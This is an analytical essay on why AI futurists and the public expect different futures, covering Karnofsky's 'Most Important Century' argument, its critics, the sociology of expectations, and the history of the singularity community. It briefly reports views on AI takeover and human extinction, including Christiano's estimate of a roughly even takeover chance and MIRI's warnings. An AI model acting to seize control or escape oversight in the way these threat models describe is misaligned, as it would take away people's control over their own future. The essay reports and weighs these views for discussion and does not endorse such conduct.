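# Weird futures: why AI futurists and the general public expect different things

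## What a weird future is, and whose expectations are compared

A weird future is one so unlike the present that most people's first reaction is to call it fiction. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the usual examples are rule by machines, people who live as computer programs, economic growth many times faster than any on record, and human extinction. Some people who build and study AI consider all of these serious possibilities for the coming decades. Many others, including some specialists, regard at least some of them as fiction. The disagreement is hard to define because people can differ about the future in several ways, and an argument that settles one difference may not settle the others.

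People can react differently even to a fairly tame forecast, such as the claim that AI will do most office work by 2040. Suppose three people read it. A researcher at an AI laboratory finds the date cautious, because she already hands much of her programming to AI systems. A labour economist thinks software will take over many tasks, but he doubts that whole jobs will go with them, and he knows how slowly firms reorganise. A nurse thinks of her brother, who processes insurance claims, and of the forms she would happily stop filling in after every shift. She does not dispute the forecast, but by the next morning she has forgotten it.

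These readers are invented, but the economist has real counterparts. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024), a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded to Elon Musk's remark to the British prime minister that "there will come a point where no job is needed". Autor argued that AI does not have to destroy jobs and could extend expertise to more workers. For the nurse, that might mean software that lets her make decisions that now require a doctor. The two views are less directly opposed than they sound, because Musk was predicting what will happen and Autor was describing what could happen.

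The researcher infers more from the forecast than the other two do. Much of AI research is office work, such as reading papers, writing code and analysing results. If AI does most office work, it probably also does much of the work of improving AI, so she takes the forecast to be mainly about AI improving AI.

### The vocabulary of large changes

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), supplied a term for what she has in mind, "transformative AI". He defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably be enough. AI might become able to do all the work of human scientists in developing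 some world-changing technology. It might become able to perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or accounted for more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might by itself cause a transition of that size.

Office work alone may or may not meet the condition about wages, but Karnofsky's reason for including that condition still applies. A system that could do so many different jobs would probably be far better than people at some of them.

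In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean a much smaller change than intended, perhaps because they had heard so much about a coming "fourth industrial revolution". To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did during the Black Death or the two world wars. So the economist and the researcher could both agree that AI will transform work, even if one of them had in mind something like the spread of the personal computer.

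Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It is a narrower idea than transformative AI, which could come from systems that outperform people in only a few important fields. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that comes from AI systems improving AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace the phrase to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. An explosion is one route to superintelligence, but people can expect superintelligence without expecting an explosion.

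An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of terms* treats such risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. A world in which people survive forever under AI systems that they can neither persuade nor remove would count as a permanent loss of prospects. Digital minds are computer systems that have experiences, including simulated people. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, covered both current kinds of machine-learning systems and computers that reproduce the workings of a biological brain. Karnofsky deliberately left consciousness out of his definition of transformative AI, so transformative AI need not involve digital minds.

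### Futurists, experts and everyone else

AI futurists are people who expect AI to transform civilisation within decades, whether they hope for that change or fear it. Some run AI companies, some campaign against those companies, and others are bloggers or philosophers with no technical role.

AI experts in general are people who research or develop AI for a living, whatever they think of its long-term future. In surveys, they are on average more optimistic about AI than the public. Many are not futurists. Karnofsky quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who compared working to stop AI from turning evil to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky allowed that Ng might be right that some forms of advanced AI are centuries away, though he had found no systematic argument for that view. When a newspaper reports that "experts" fear extinction, it matters whether the reporter asked a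 broad sample of the field or a few futurists within it.

The public is everyone else, and it is no more uniform than the other two groups. Many of its members tell pollsters that AI might threaten human survival, so it would be wrong to assume that they dismiss the idea. The laboratory researcher in the example is both a futurist and an expert, and the nurse belongs to the public. The economist is harder to place because his expertise is in employment rather than AI, and different surveys would classify him differently.

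### From picturing a future to acting on it

People can differ in what they can imagine, what they think possible, what they expect and what they act on. The forecast about office work involves all four, and the three readers start to disagree at different ones.

Imagination is what a person can picture in detail. The researcher can describe an insurance office in 2040 where AI systems settle the claims overnight and a few people read the unusual cases in the morning. The economist can picture that office too, but he keeps adding new occupations around it because earlier waves of machinery brought them, and he can't picture an economy in which none appear. The nurse vividly pictures an empty room with the lights off, but not who pays her brother's rent. Picturing a future in this way is different from predicting it, and *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) bases an interview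 method on that distinction.

Judgments of possibility are harder to compare, because people mean different things by "possible." Ng put evil AI hundreds or thousands of years away, which for practical purposes is the same as calling it impossible. The office forecast is ambiguous in a similar way. Karnofsky's definition covers what AI systems are capable of, whereas the forecast is about what they will do, which also depends on managers, regulators and customers who may prefer a human voice. The economist accepts that software could perform every task in the building by 2040 but doubts that anyone will let it, so the researcher would not answer his objection by showing him another demonstration of what AI can do.

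What seems possible to a person also depends on the people around them. *Back to the Future* (Suckert, 2022), a review of sociological work on imagined futures, describes the phenomenologist Alfred Schütz's view that people use a shared stock of "recipes" to sort future possibilities into practicable ones and illusions. The researcher's stock comes from a workplace where new products often do what seemed impossible a year earlier, while the nurse's comes from a hospital where new software tends to arrive late and break. Both are learning from experience, and it is not obvious whose experience is the better guide to 2040.

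Expectation comes in degrees, which everyday talk tends to ignore. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. He was moderately confident of that figure and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1 per cent. At the lower end of his range, transformative AI would probably not arrive in that period, so a yes-or-no question would have grouped him with people who had never thought about it.

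Many people form expectations about AI by extrapolating from the tools they already use. *Shifting job expectations in the era of generative AI hype* found that the journalists and copywriters it studied saw AI as an aid to efficiency and quality and did not expect it to radically disrupt their work. The study attributes these moderate expectations partly to distrust of excited media coverage and partly to the participants' own experience with ChatGPT, whose limits they assumed would persist. That assumption is sensible for a mature technology, but the limits of a rapidly changing one may disappear within the period being forecast.

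People's actions do not closely follow their expectations. Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority on the basis of a probability of only 10 per cent or more. He reasoned as a funder looking for outcomes so large that they justify the money even if they are unlikely. The nurse might think it more likely than not that AI will do most office work by 2040 and still change nothing, since she has a mortgage and a night shift, and no idea what she would do differently. The issue lacks salience for her, where salience is the degree to which an issue occupies people and guides what they do, as opposed to what they say when asked.

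The same gap exists inside the AI industry. Hautala and Ahlqvist (2022), in *Integrating futures imaginaries, expectations and anticipatory practices*, interviewed 26 people who developed or applied AI in Finland and Singapore, two countries with ambitious national AI strategies. Some simply went along with the enthusiasm. Others took a more critical role in developing AI and worked to educate people about it. Twenty-six interviews are too few to show how common either response is, but they do show that people who work in AI respond to its future in different ways.

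### Whether the future would be good

Two people may imagine the same future and think it equally likely, but disagree about whether they want it. The researcher hopes that AI which does office work will also cure diseases, while a colleague who expects the same timetable fears that people will lose control of it. The economist wants to know who will own the machines, and the nurse's brother likes his job and may not want AI to take it.

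Oldenburg and Papyshev examined this kind of difference by comparing three manifestos. In the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to wipe humanity out, and wants governments to halt or strictly regulate its development. In the second, the investor Marc Andreessen expects intelligence and energy to feed each other's growth until material scarcity ends, and he sees regulation as an obstacle. Both are futurists' positions, but they are opposed on regulation. In the third, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms to marginalised communities, rejects the premise that the technology must arrive at all and defends the right to refuse harmful systems. One manifesto per camp is thin evidence of what the camp's members believe, but the comparison does show that people who expect enormous change can either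 welcome or dread it.

Hopeful futures can sound as fictional as frightening ones. In the autumn of 2024, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, each published an essay on what AI might bring. Amodei's described a future in which most diseases are defeated and people live twice as long. Someone who finds extinction by AI too strange to believe has much the same reason to doubt that people will live to 150.

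### What expectations do before anyone can check them

Nobody can check the office forecast until 2040, but it can have effects well before then. Suppose the directors of an insurance company believe it, so they buy AI systems and stop training junior clerks. Students notice and avoid the trade, investors put money into AI laboratories, and the laboratories hire more researchers. Each party acts partly on a guess about what the others will do, and together their actions make the forecast somewhat more likely to come true.

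Sociologists have studied this process in many technologies. The field takes its name from work such as *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) gave it a standard statement. According to Barkett's summary of their argument in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), promising a technology helps to attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise easier to keep. Brown and Michael argue that this matters most before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep paying even though nobody has yet shown that the product is useful.

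Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how a technological promise develops. It begins as a vague picture of a possible world. Researchers and funders turn it into specific requirements, which justify a budget and a protected space in which to work. After several rounds, the gap between promise and technology may narrow. If it stays open, expectations can collapse suddenly and lose their power to coordinate people. They sometimes return years later in almost the same form. AI has been through such collapses, known as AI winters.

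Vicsek and Pinter point out that expectations of harm can also produce caution and calls for regulation. If a forecast of mass unemployment led governments to restrict automation, the forecast would be less likely to come true.

Critics of the AI industry use these ideas against it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can, create an illusion of consensus and make a speculative technology look inevitable. Barkett finds a similar pattern in the essays by Altman and Amodei, each of which presents AGI as the next stage of history and implies that its author's company is indispensable. It is reasonable to suspect that these forecasts are self-serving, since both men need investors to believe them, but a motive for making a forecast is poor evidence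 that the forecast is wrong. Barkett's close reading of two texts also cannot show whether readers were persuaded.

Jasanoff and Kim (2009) apply a related idea, the sociotechnical imaginary, to whole societies. It is a vision of a desirable society, attainable through science and technology, that people hold in common and institutions keep in place. *Containing the Atom* compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and needed containment. In South Korea, the dominant picture was of nuclear power as a means of development. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Jasanoff and Kim attribute much of the contrast to these imaginaries. An imaginary is broader and vaguer than an expectation, which can belong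 to one person and concern one date, and people may share an imaginary without ever having stated it.

Imaginaries can also hide choices. Vicsek (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, found that the leading expert positions on AI and employment treat the technology as the actor and play down uncertainty, which makes some conversations possible and hinders others. The forecast that AI will do most office work by 2040 has the same defect, because it leaves out the managers, unions and legislatures that have a say in the outcome.

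The public has such pictures too, as companies and governments do. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* stresses that publics form their own imaginaries, including ones of the people in power, and use them to hold policymakers responsible. An AI laboratory can raise money on its vision of 2040 whether or not the nurse shares it, but a government that wants to act on that vision will eventually need her vote.

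## The argument that no ordinary future is available: Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"

In a 2021 series of blog posts, Holden Karnofsky argued that every view of humanity's long-run future is strange, even the cautious ones, so strangeness alone is no reason to reject a forecast. Most people treat an ordinary future as the default and expect anyone who predicts something stranger to prove it, but Karnofsky argued that there is no ordinary future to default to.

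Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had started out recommending global health charities. In his summary of the series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he admits that the thesis has a "wacky, sci-fi feel". He said in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that he wrote the series because his organisation was making very large decisions about money and talent based on reasoning that existed only in conversations and shared documents, where sceptics could not examine it. He later moved into the AI industry, and a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast episode, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, introduces him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff.

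### From the galaxy to this century

Karnofsky's argument begins with a timeline of the galaxy, which he drew in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has yet settled the stars. If people or their digital descendants spread from Earth, they could fill the Milky Way in about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and probably much sooner. On that timeline, a hundred thousand years is less than a pixel wide.

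He then considers two kinds of doubter. A conservative agrees that people will settle the galaxy but thinks it will take 500 years, or 100,000. The delay is too small to see on the chart, and the conservative still has to believe that everyone now alive is among the first of a vast number of people. A sceptic thinks it will never happen, perhaps because space settlement is impossible, or nobody wants it, or humanity destroys itself first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 per cent. But he finds it strange to be nearly certain of them, because that would take great confidence about the limits of technology and the choices of people not yet born.

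*This Can't Go On* charts the world economy twice. The chart that begins in 1950 shows steady growth of a few per cent a year, and Karnofsky suspects that most people have something like it in mind, which would lead them to expect more of the same. The chart that begins in 5000 BC is almost flat until the last few centuries, when it turns nearly vertical, and someone who pictures growth this way will wonder whether it is about to stop, explode or collapse. If he is right, futurists and other people differ partly because they extrapolate from different stretches of history.

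Karnofsky finds a possible cause of explosive growth in how economies used to grow. For most of history, larger harvests fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas led to larger harvests. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when societies began using extra wealth to make people richer instead of to support a larger population. AI that could do everything scientists and engineers do would restore the loop, because extra wealth could again produce more researchers. Karnofsky calls such a system PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). He suggests that it could bring about in ten years developments that might otherwise take 100,000 years.

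In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky attached probabilities to these steps. He put the chance of something like PASTA at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrives, he sees at least an even chance that humans as we know them soon cease to be the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whatever takes over can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these two chances by the two-thirds figure for 2100 gives at least one in six. His stated range for this being the "most important century" is 15 to 30 per cent, so he considers it less likely than not.

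Karnofsky was sceptical of the claim for many years, and he writes that its wildness was probably the biggest single reason. He imagines his readers thinking that he is far more likely to have delusions of grandeur than to live at a turning point in galactic history, and he says the same thought held him back. He changed his mind after deciding that humanity's situation is wild on any view. So at least one prominent futurist began with the reaction that many members of the public have, and came to give it less weight.

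### Two per cent a year for 8,200 years

The claim that growth cannot continue rests on compound interest. Suppose the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, which is Karnofsky's estimate of recent growth in the most developed economies. It then doubles about every 35 years. Over 8,200 years it doubles some 234 times:

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

The economy would end up about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Karnofsky estimates that the Milky Way contains about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. He uses a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, which raises the count further. Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Nobody could bring in atoms from other galaxies within 8,200 years, because even light takes longer than that to cross the Milky Way.

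Changing the inputs makes little difference. With a thousand times as many atoms in the galaxy, growth at 2 per cent would reach the limit only about 350 years later. Halving the growth rate doubles the time to roughly 16,000 years, which is still brief compared with the whole timeline. An economy that doubled every year would reach one present-day economy per atom in less than 250 years.

Several readers objected to measuring an economy by counting atoms, because output is a measure of value and one medicine can be worth more than another without containing more matter. Karnofsky answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a thought experiment. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy had a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2 per cent would reach that total in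 about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, mostly because he gives the year ten times too many seconds, but at this growth rate a factor of ten adds little more than a century.) For growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each atom's year would have to become about 20 billion times more valuable.

He concedes that he never meant the calculation as a mathematical proof, and that people might discover something that valuable. But then anyone who expects 2 per cent growth to last 10,000 years is predicting a transformation of human experience far stranger than a slowdown.

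For practical purposes, the calculation rules out endless growth at today's rate. It sets an outer limit thousands of years away, but it does not show when before then such growth will end, or why. It does not involve AI, and the arithmetic would be the same if growth ended because researchers ran out of ideas, populations shrank or there was a nuclear war.

### A slowdown that nobody notices

Someone could accept all of this and still expect an ordinary life. Suppose growth declines in a straight line from 2 per cent to zero over the next three centuries. The rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point each year, which nobody could detect among the usual booms and recessions. By the end, the economy would be about twenty times its present size. People would be very rich by current standards, but no generation would have lived through a sudden break.

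Karnofsky allows that growth may fall gradually. In the interview, he says that people alive today would then be living at the tail end of the fastest economic growth there will ever be, which is a wild position to be in. That may be so, but "wild" here describes the present's place in history rather than what the future will be like. The nurse from the earlier example could agree that she lives near the peak of a unique boom and still expect 2060 to look like 2026 with better medicines.

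The galactic timeline has a similar weakness. Karnofsky reports that people often responded to his growth argument by saying, in effect, "Call me in a few thousand years". In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he replies that far more people may live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, so anything that affects them all matters enormously. He also finds that the long view makes it easier to see how recent cars, cranes and aeroplanes are, which weakens the assumption that the world will stay as it is.

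These are reasons to care about the distant future and to keep an open mind, but they contain almost no information about the next thirty years. On a chart where 100,000 years take up less than a pixel, forecasts for 2050 and the year 90,000 fall in the same place. Almost all of the series' claims about this century in particular depend on the forecast that AI will automate research.

### Who has to prove what

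Karnofsky devotes a whole post to the reaction that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. He tries to express this reaction as a prior probability, the probability someone would assign before looking at the specific evidence. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it will contain tens of millions of centuries, and only one of them can be the most important. The prior for this century is then less than 1 in 10 million. The evidence would have to multiply the odds by roughly two to four million to reach his own estimate of 15 to 30 per cent.

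He then argues that the starting point is too low. If people ever launch a galactic civilisation, it seems reasonable to think they will do so within the next thousand centuries, which gives each of those centuries a chance of about 1 in 1,000. His estimate is still about a hundred times higher than that. To justify the difference, he points to signs that this century is unusual, such as its rapid growth and the fact that serious work on AI began only in the 1950s.

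An Open Philanthropy report estimated how likely artificial general intelligence should seem to someone who knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. A few decades of failure are weak evidence that a task is very hard, especially when the effort is growing quickly. The report's best guesses were 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Moving from 20 per cent to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires evidence that multiplies the odds by eight, far less than two million.

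The two burdens of proof differ so much because the prior of 1 in 10 million applies to the claim that this is the most important century of all time, while the prior of 20 per cent applies to the claim that a certain kind of machine will exist by 2100. It is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second. Governments and funders would have to act on the forecast about machines even if a later century turned out to matter more.

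Another objection is that if AI were about to transform the economy, growth in rich countries should already be speeding up, and in 2021 it was not. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable perspective and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He answers that growth has accelerated over most of economic history, and cites a projection by his colleague David Roodman in which growth becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065. Roodman advised readers to take the projection loosely because his model does not fully accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution.

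Karnofsky also objects that being suspicious of all grand claims would mislead the people who really do live in the most important century. It would, but a low prior only means that more evidence is needed to believe such a claim, and most people who have thought their own cause uniquely important have been wrong.

Spencer Becker-Kahn, who read drafts of the series as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought Karnofsky was evading the burden of proof. In a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that Karnofsky never says how to measure a century's importance, so nobody can check whether this one is the most important. He also argued that listing ways in which the century is special doesn't help. A special circumstance can make an unlikely event more probable, but someone has to show that it does, and Becker-Kahn found no argument that a century of fast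 growth is especially likely to produce transformative AI.

Becker-Kahn also objected to the word "wild", because a writer who keeps admitting that a thesis sounds crazy can ease readers' doubts without answering them, and can make believers feel they belong to a clever minority. He was puzzled that Karnofsky treats a delay of 100,000 years as unimportant in a series about one particular century.

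Some forum members replied that Becker-Kahn was judging accessible blog posts by the standards of academic philosophy. They also said he had misread a remark about rigour, which described Karnofsky's general approach to strange ideas rather than the posts themselves. One wanted him to attack the strongest version of the argument instead. Becker-Kahn had anticipated that request in his essay, where he pointed out that a critic who must first make a vague argument precise is doing the author's work.

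He is right about the title claim, which is so vague that readers can agree with it while believing quite different things. His point about growth is less convincing. Any given invention is more likely to arrive in a century when science and wealth advance unusually fast. The feedback loop between wealth and ideas also explains why an automated researcher would matter more than most inventions, though it does not show how fast the loop would run.

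### Whether machines can keep improving machines

The singularity hypothesis predicts an intelligence explosion that quickly makes AI systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at anything like the required rate. He thinks the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

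He expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in medicine. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Bottlenecks are another problem. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but cannot speed up the rest, it runs only ten times faster. Hardware is also approaching physical limits, and exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in measures such as chess ratings and the accuracy of weather forecasts.

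His example of a misleading curve is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 extended the accelerating trend and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The actual population that year was a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Karnofsky tells much the same story about population, but he concludes that a feedback loop broke and that AI might repair it, while Thorstad takes the story as a warning against extending accelerating curves.

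Thorstad argues against a more extreme claim than any Karnofsky needs. He sets aside some weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Karnofsky's argument requires an enormous amount of automated research, which might come from a very large number of systems no smarter than a good scientist.

Defenders of rapid growth also reply that progress can accelerate even while ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI ability needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the available research labour, because AI systems do the work. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research, it takes a quarter longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI systems do all the work. Whether research labour grows faster than the amount of research needed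 is an empirical question. Critics add that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would share the same blind spots, so they might contribute much less than a thousand different people.

The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* took a position between the two camps. It held that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do, by enough to matter for safety. This is a fair verdict, because Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt a transformation within days or months, but those reasons count much less against one that takes decades.

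### Science fiction and the missing middle

The claim that no ordinary future is available has since appeared in blunter forms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's online supplement includes an entry called *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, which argues that fiction is a poor guide both to what will happen and to what won't. H. G. Wells described nuclear bombs in a 1914 novel. In 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt in a letter to build one before Germany did. If Roosevelt had ignored the letter because he had first met the idea in Wells's novel, he would have been following the absurdity heuristic, which means judging a claim improbable because it sounds absurd. The example answers the objection that AI resembles fiction, but it gives no positive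 reason to expect superintelligence, since novelists have also described many things that never happened.

The entry also contains a stronger claim, that expecting a "normal" future seems to require believing that machines will never surpass human intelligence. But a person who expects machines to overtake people in 2150 can consistently expect a normal 2050. This is close to the entry's own conclusion that the future will certainly become weird and the open question is when, which is also the question that matters for the nurse's mortgage.

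Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, took the argument to animal-welfare campaigners, some of whom were planning for a world with both transformative AI and factory farms. He told them that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows, because it reaches a natural limit or people decide to stop, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds and self-copying probes that travel between the stars. One writer had suggested that the farm lobby might keep obstructing cultivated meat (grown from animal cells) even after artificial general intelligence arrives. Dickens thought this made no sense, because such an intelligence would replace human judgment in politics as well as in the laboratory.

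He had found a real inconsistency in how people often think about AI. They imagine that it will revolutionise the one thing they are discussing and leave everything around it unchanged. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, which Dickens recommends, argues more modestly that planning for a fairly normal world may amount to betting that advanced AI will come late or will not be very transformative. That bet can be sensible if the planners know they are making it.

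The dichotomy is too strong. Dickens describes a case that doesn't fit neatly into either half, where AI stops at the level of a very able human, and he expects almost total unemployment even then. His use of "transformative" is also a problem, because Karnofsky's definition requires only a change as large as the industrial revolution, which made factory farming possible and left Britain with a monarch and a parliament. AI systems could do most of the world's research and still have to wait for builders, regulators and voters, which is roughly what people who regard AI as a normal technology expect.

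A middle ground could also exist temporarily. If it takes 25 years to get from today's systems to superintelligence, campaigners will spend most of their careers in the world that Dickens calls implausible. In the discussion under his post, he accepted that artificial general intelligence might not come soon and that planning for slower progress has value. He expects superintelligence to follow shortly after AI reaches the human level, which would make the middle period brief, but if Thorstad is right about bottlenecks, it could last beyond the lifetime of everyone now alive.

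## A community in which radical AI futures are ordinary

Karnofsky took years to get past the feeling that his thesis was too wild to be true. When he published it in 2021, a small network of people had already been discussing superhuman machines and simulated brains for about thirty years, and they considered these everyday topics. Some of them later advised or worked for the companies that build AI, and others now campaign to stop those companies.

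### From a mailing list to the AI laboratories

In the 1990s much of the network met on the Extropians email list, a forum for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Over two weeks in September, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) used the list to debate the singularity, the point at which minds greater than human ones begin to drive events. The programmer Hal Finney asked whether humans could understand such minds. The others included the economist Robin Hanson, the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the term, and Yudkowsky, then nineteen. Transhumanists had also been working out how to copy a brain into software by modelling its cells, which might work even if nobody understood how the brain thinks.

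The tone could be very casual. When a newcomer asked the following summer what people meant by "surviving" the singularity, one member answered that the times might get too interesting for monkeys. Yudkowsky (1999) disagreed, writing that given a worldwide computer network, some self-improving AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". He added that this was at least the idea.

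He then wanted to bring about the singularity. His *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) listed the technologies and resources this would take and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and came to oppose the project it was founded to carry out.

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on a blog about "foom", their nickname for an intelligence explosion so sudden that one AI system overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it likely and Hanson did not. The next year Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well on which AI was a constant subject. Yudkowsky's institute published the argument as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013, when Hanson was affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both men had been regulars on the old mailing list, and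 discussing its most popular subject was now part of their jobs.

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, developed alongside LessWrong and shared many of its members. In the movement, Open Philanthropy funded research on AI risk, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours urged graduates to work on it.

The belief that AI could destroy humanity goes back to the origins of many AI laboratories, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He later credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence and with helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took the goal seriously.

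Paul Christiano's career, described in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), shows how far such ideas have spread. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, ran safety at the American government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even.

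### How much strangeness a listener can take

People in the network noticed early that outsiders found their conversations alarming. In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock levels" to measure this gap by the technologies a person is comfortable with. Level 0 covers the familiar technology of the present, and level 1 covers its frontier, such as virtual reality. Level 2 adds medical immortality and space exploration, level 3 adds human-level AI and the copying of minds into computers, and level 4 adds the singularity and the end of life as we know it.

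His practical rule was that it is hard to introduce people to an idea more than one level above their own. Someone still nervous about virtual reality can follow a conversation about medical immortality, but will find copying minds frightening even if the argument is convincing. The Foresight Institute's *yudkowskys scale of future shock levels* recommended the scale as a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas to spread, and suggested that careful wording could move people up it. The institute added that it was not endorsing any level as correct.

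Yudkowsky (2000) complained that nearly everyone used shock levels to describe what fascinated people, when he had meant them to record what no longer shocked people. By his measure, New Age believers scored below zero because pyramids still impressed them. A former believer in the singularity, commenting on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, said he was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen. He added that people at level 4 naturally regard each step up as progress towards the truth, but that this is only how things look from level 4. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that shocking people is a sign of being right.

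So the scale measures how used a person is to radical ideas about the future. Years of talk about superintelligence can free someone from the absurdity heuristic, the tendency to dismiss ideas because they sound absurd. This is useful if the heuristic was the only thing keeping them from taking an idea seriously. But those years can also dull the surprise that would sometimes have alerted them to a mistake.

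Effective altruists later gave advocates advice for dealing with people at lower levels. They said an advocate has a limited stock of "weirdness points" and should spend them carefully. Someone who asks friends to give away half their income, become vegan, have their bodies frozen at death and worry about hostile AI probably won't persuade them to do any of it. They recommended choosing one cause and being conventional in everything else, including clothes. The blogger gwern, in *weirdness points*, credits Hanson with similar advice and speaks of an "idiosyncrasy budget".

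Critics within the movement replied that the stock is not fixed, because ideas stop being weird when people hear them often. They also worried that members who strike others as odd for reasons they can't help might conclude that their mere presence harms the cause. Soares gives nearly the opposite advice in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a person who seems ashamed of believing that AI may kill everyone teaches others to treat that belief as shameful. Both sides reasoned mostly from experience. Supporters of the cautious advice tended to overlook the risk that outsiders may feel deceived if they find out that insiders save their strangest expectations for private conversation.

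### How a strange idea becomes an ordinary one

Selection probably explains part of the difference between insiders and everyone else, because people who already find radical AI futures plausible are the most likely to join a field devoted to them. Early evidence comes from a survey in 2012 and 2013, in which Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 or 30 years after that.

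| | Philosophy of AI conference | AGI conferences | Greek AI researchers | 100 most-cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 43 of 88 | 72 of 111 | 26 of about 250 | 29 of 100 |
| Even chance of human-level AI by (median) | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of it (median) | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of it (median) | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
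| Existential catastrophe (mean) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

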